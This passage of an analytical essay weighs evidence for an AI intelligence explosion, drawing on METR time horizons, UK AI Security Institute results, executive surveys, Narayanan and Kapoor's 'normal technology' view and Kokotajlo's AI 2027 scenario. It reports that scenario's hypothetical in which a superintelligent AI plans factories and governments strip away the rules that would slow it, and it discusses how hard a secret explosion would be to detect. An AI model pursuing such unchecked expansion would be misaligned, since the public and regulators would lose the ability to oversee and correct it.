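METR uses a measure closer to real work, called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and 2026 estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months or less. Early in 2026 METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it warns that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. A jump from 16 hours to 60 could therefore have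 happened in the summer without appearing in the figures. To measure longer horizons, METR would need many more tasks that take people several days, which are expensive to write and to time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of the previous trend in computer security. Security tasks suit the training that companies now use because a computer can check whether a break-in has worked. The same is true of programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in such narrow skills, and the broad skills that most jobs require might not accelerate with them.

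The tests' results differ partly because they measure different things. A new test of one skill can show a steep rise, a broad index averages many such rises into a steadier line, and an old test stops showing progress once models have mastered it. Together the tests are good evidence that AI has improved faster since 2024, but weak evidence against a future leap, since Yudkowsky also expected the figures to look ordinary before one.

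### From capability to the economy

Christiano's forecast was about economic output, which has not grown at anything near 19 per cent a year. US productivity has been growing at about 2 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

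If Clark is right about 2028, that counts against Christiano's forecast. An economy set to double over the four years before an explosion in 2028 should already be growing very fast. His forecast could still be right if the explosion comes much later, or if the economy takes years to respond to it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's picture, in which capability advances rapidly while output barely changes, would fit better.

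Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the economy will take decades to respond to advances in AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work. A leap in methods doesn't speed up the later stages much. Hospitals, for example, adopted a program meant to detect sepsis, and an outside check found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After experiences like that, institutions test carefully and regulators get involved. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures that suggest rapid adoption. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

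The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others think this caution will matter much less. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario they published in the same month, a leading company has AI programmers better than any human by early 2027. These make its research only about four times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Better AI researchers follow within months, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence. Until then, most of the economy looks fairly normal. Afterwards, the AI plans factories and robots, and governments remove rules that would slow it down, for fear of losing to China.

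The early part of an intelligence explosion depends on a few AI companies adopting AI, not on hospitals or regulators. Those companies are AI's keenest users. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a good argument against sudden economic change but a weak one against sudden progress inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laboratories depend on the outside world too. Makers of driverless cars, for instance, had to test them on real roads, a few at a time, to learn where they failed. Their reply seems right for AI that has to deal with people and physical objects, but it is less persuasive for AI meant to write better training software, since the company can check the results in its own data centre.

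In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article on what they agree about. They expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, and models to master most existing tests soon while still failing at some everyday tasks. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds what they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also accept that it may not arrive this decade. They disagree mainly about how likely it is to come soon and how quickly it could then change the world.

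Both groups think a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Public tests and economic statistics would be slow to reveal it. Cunningham and colleagues list more useful figures that companies could safely publish, such as how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI has made. The companies have released some of this, but hardly anything about how much computing their AI researchers use.
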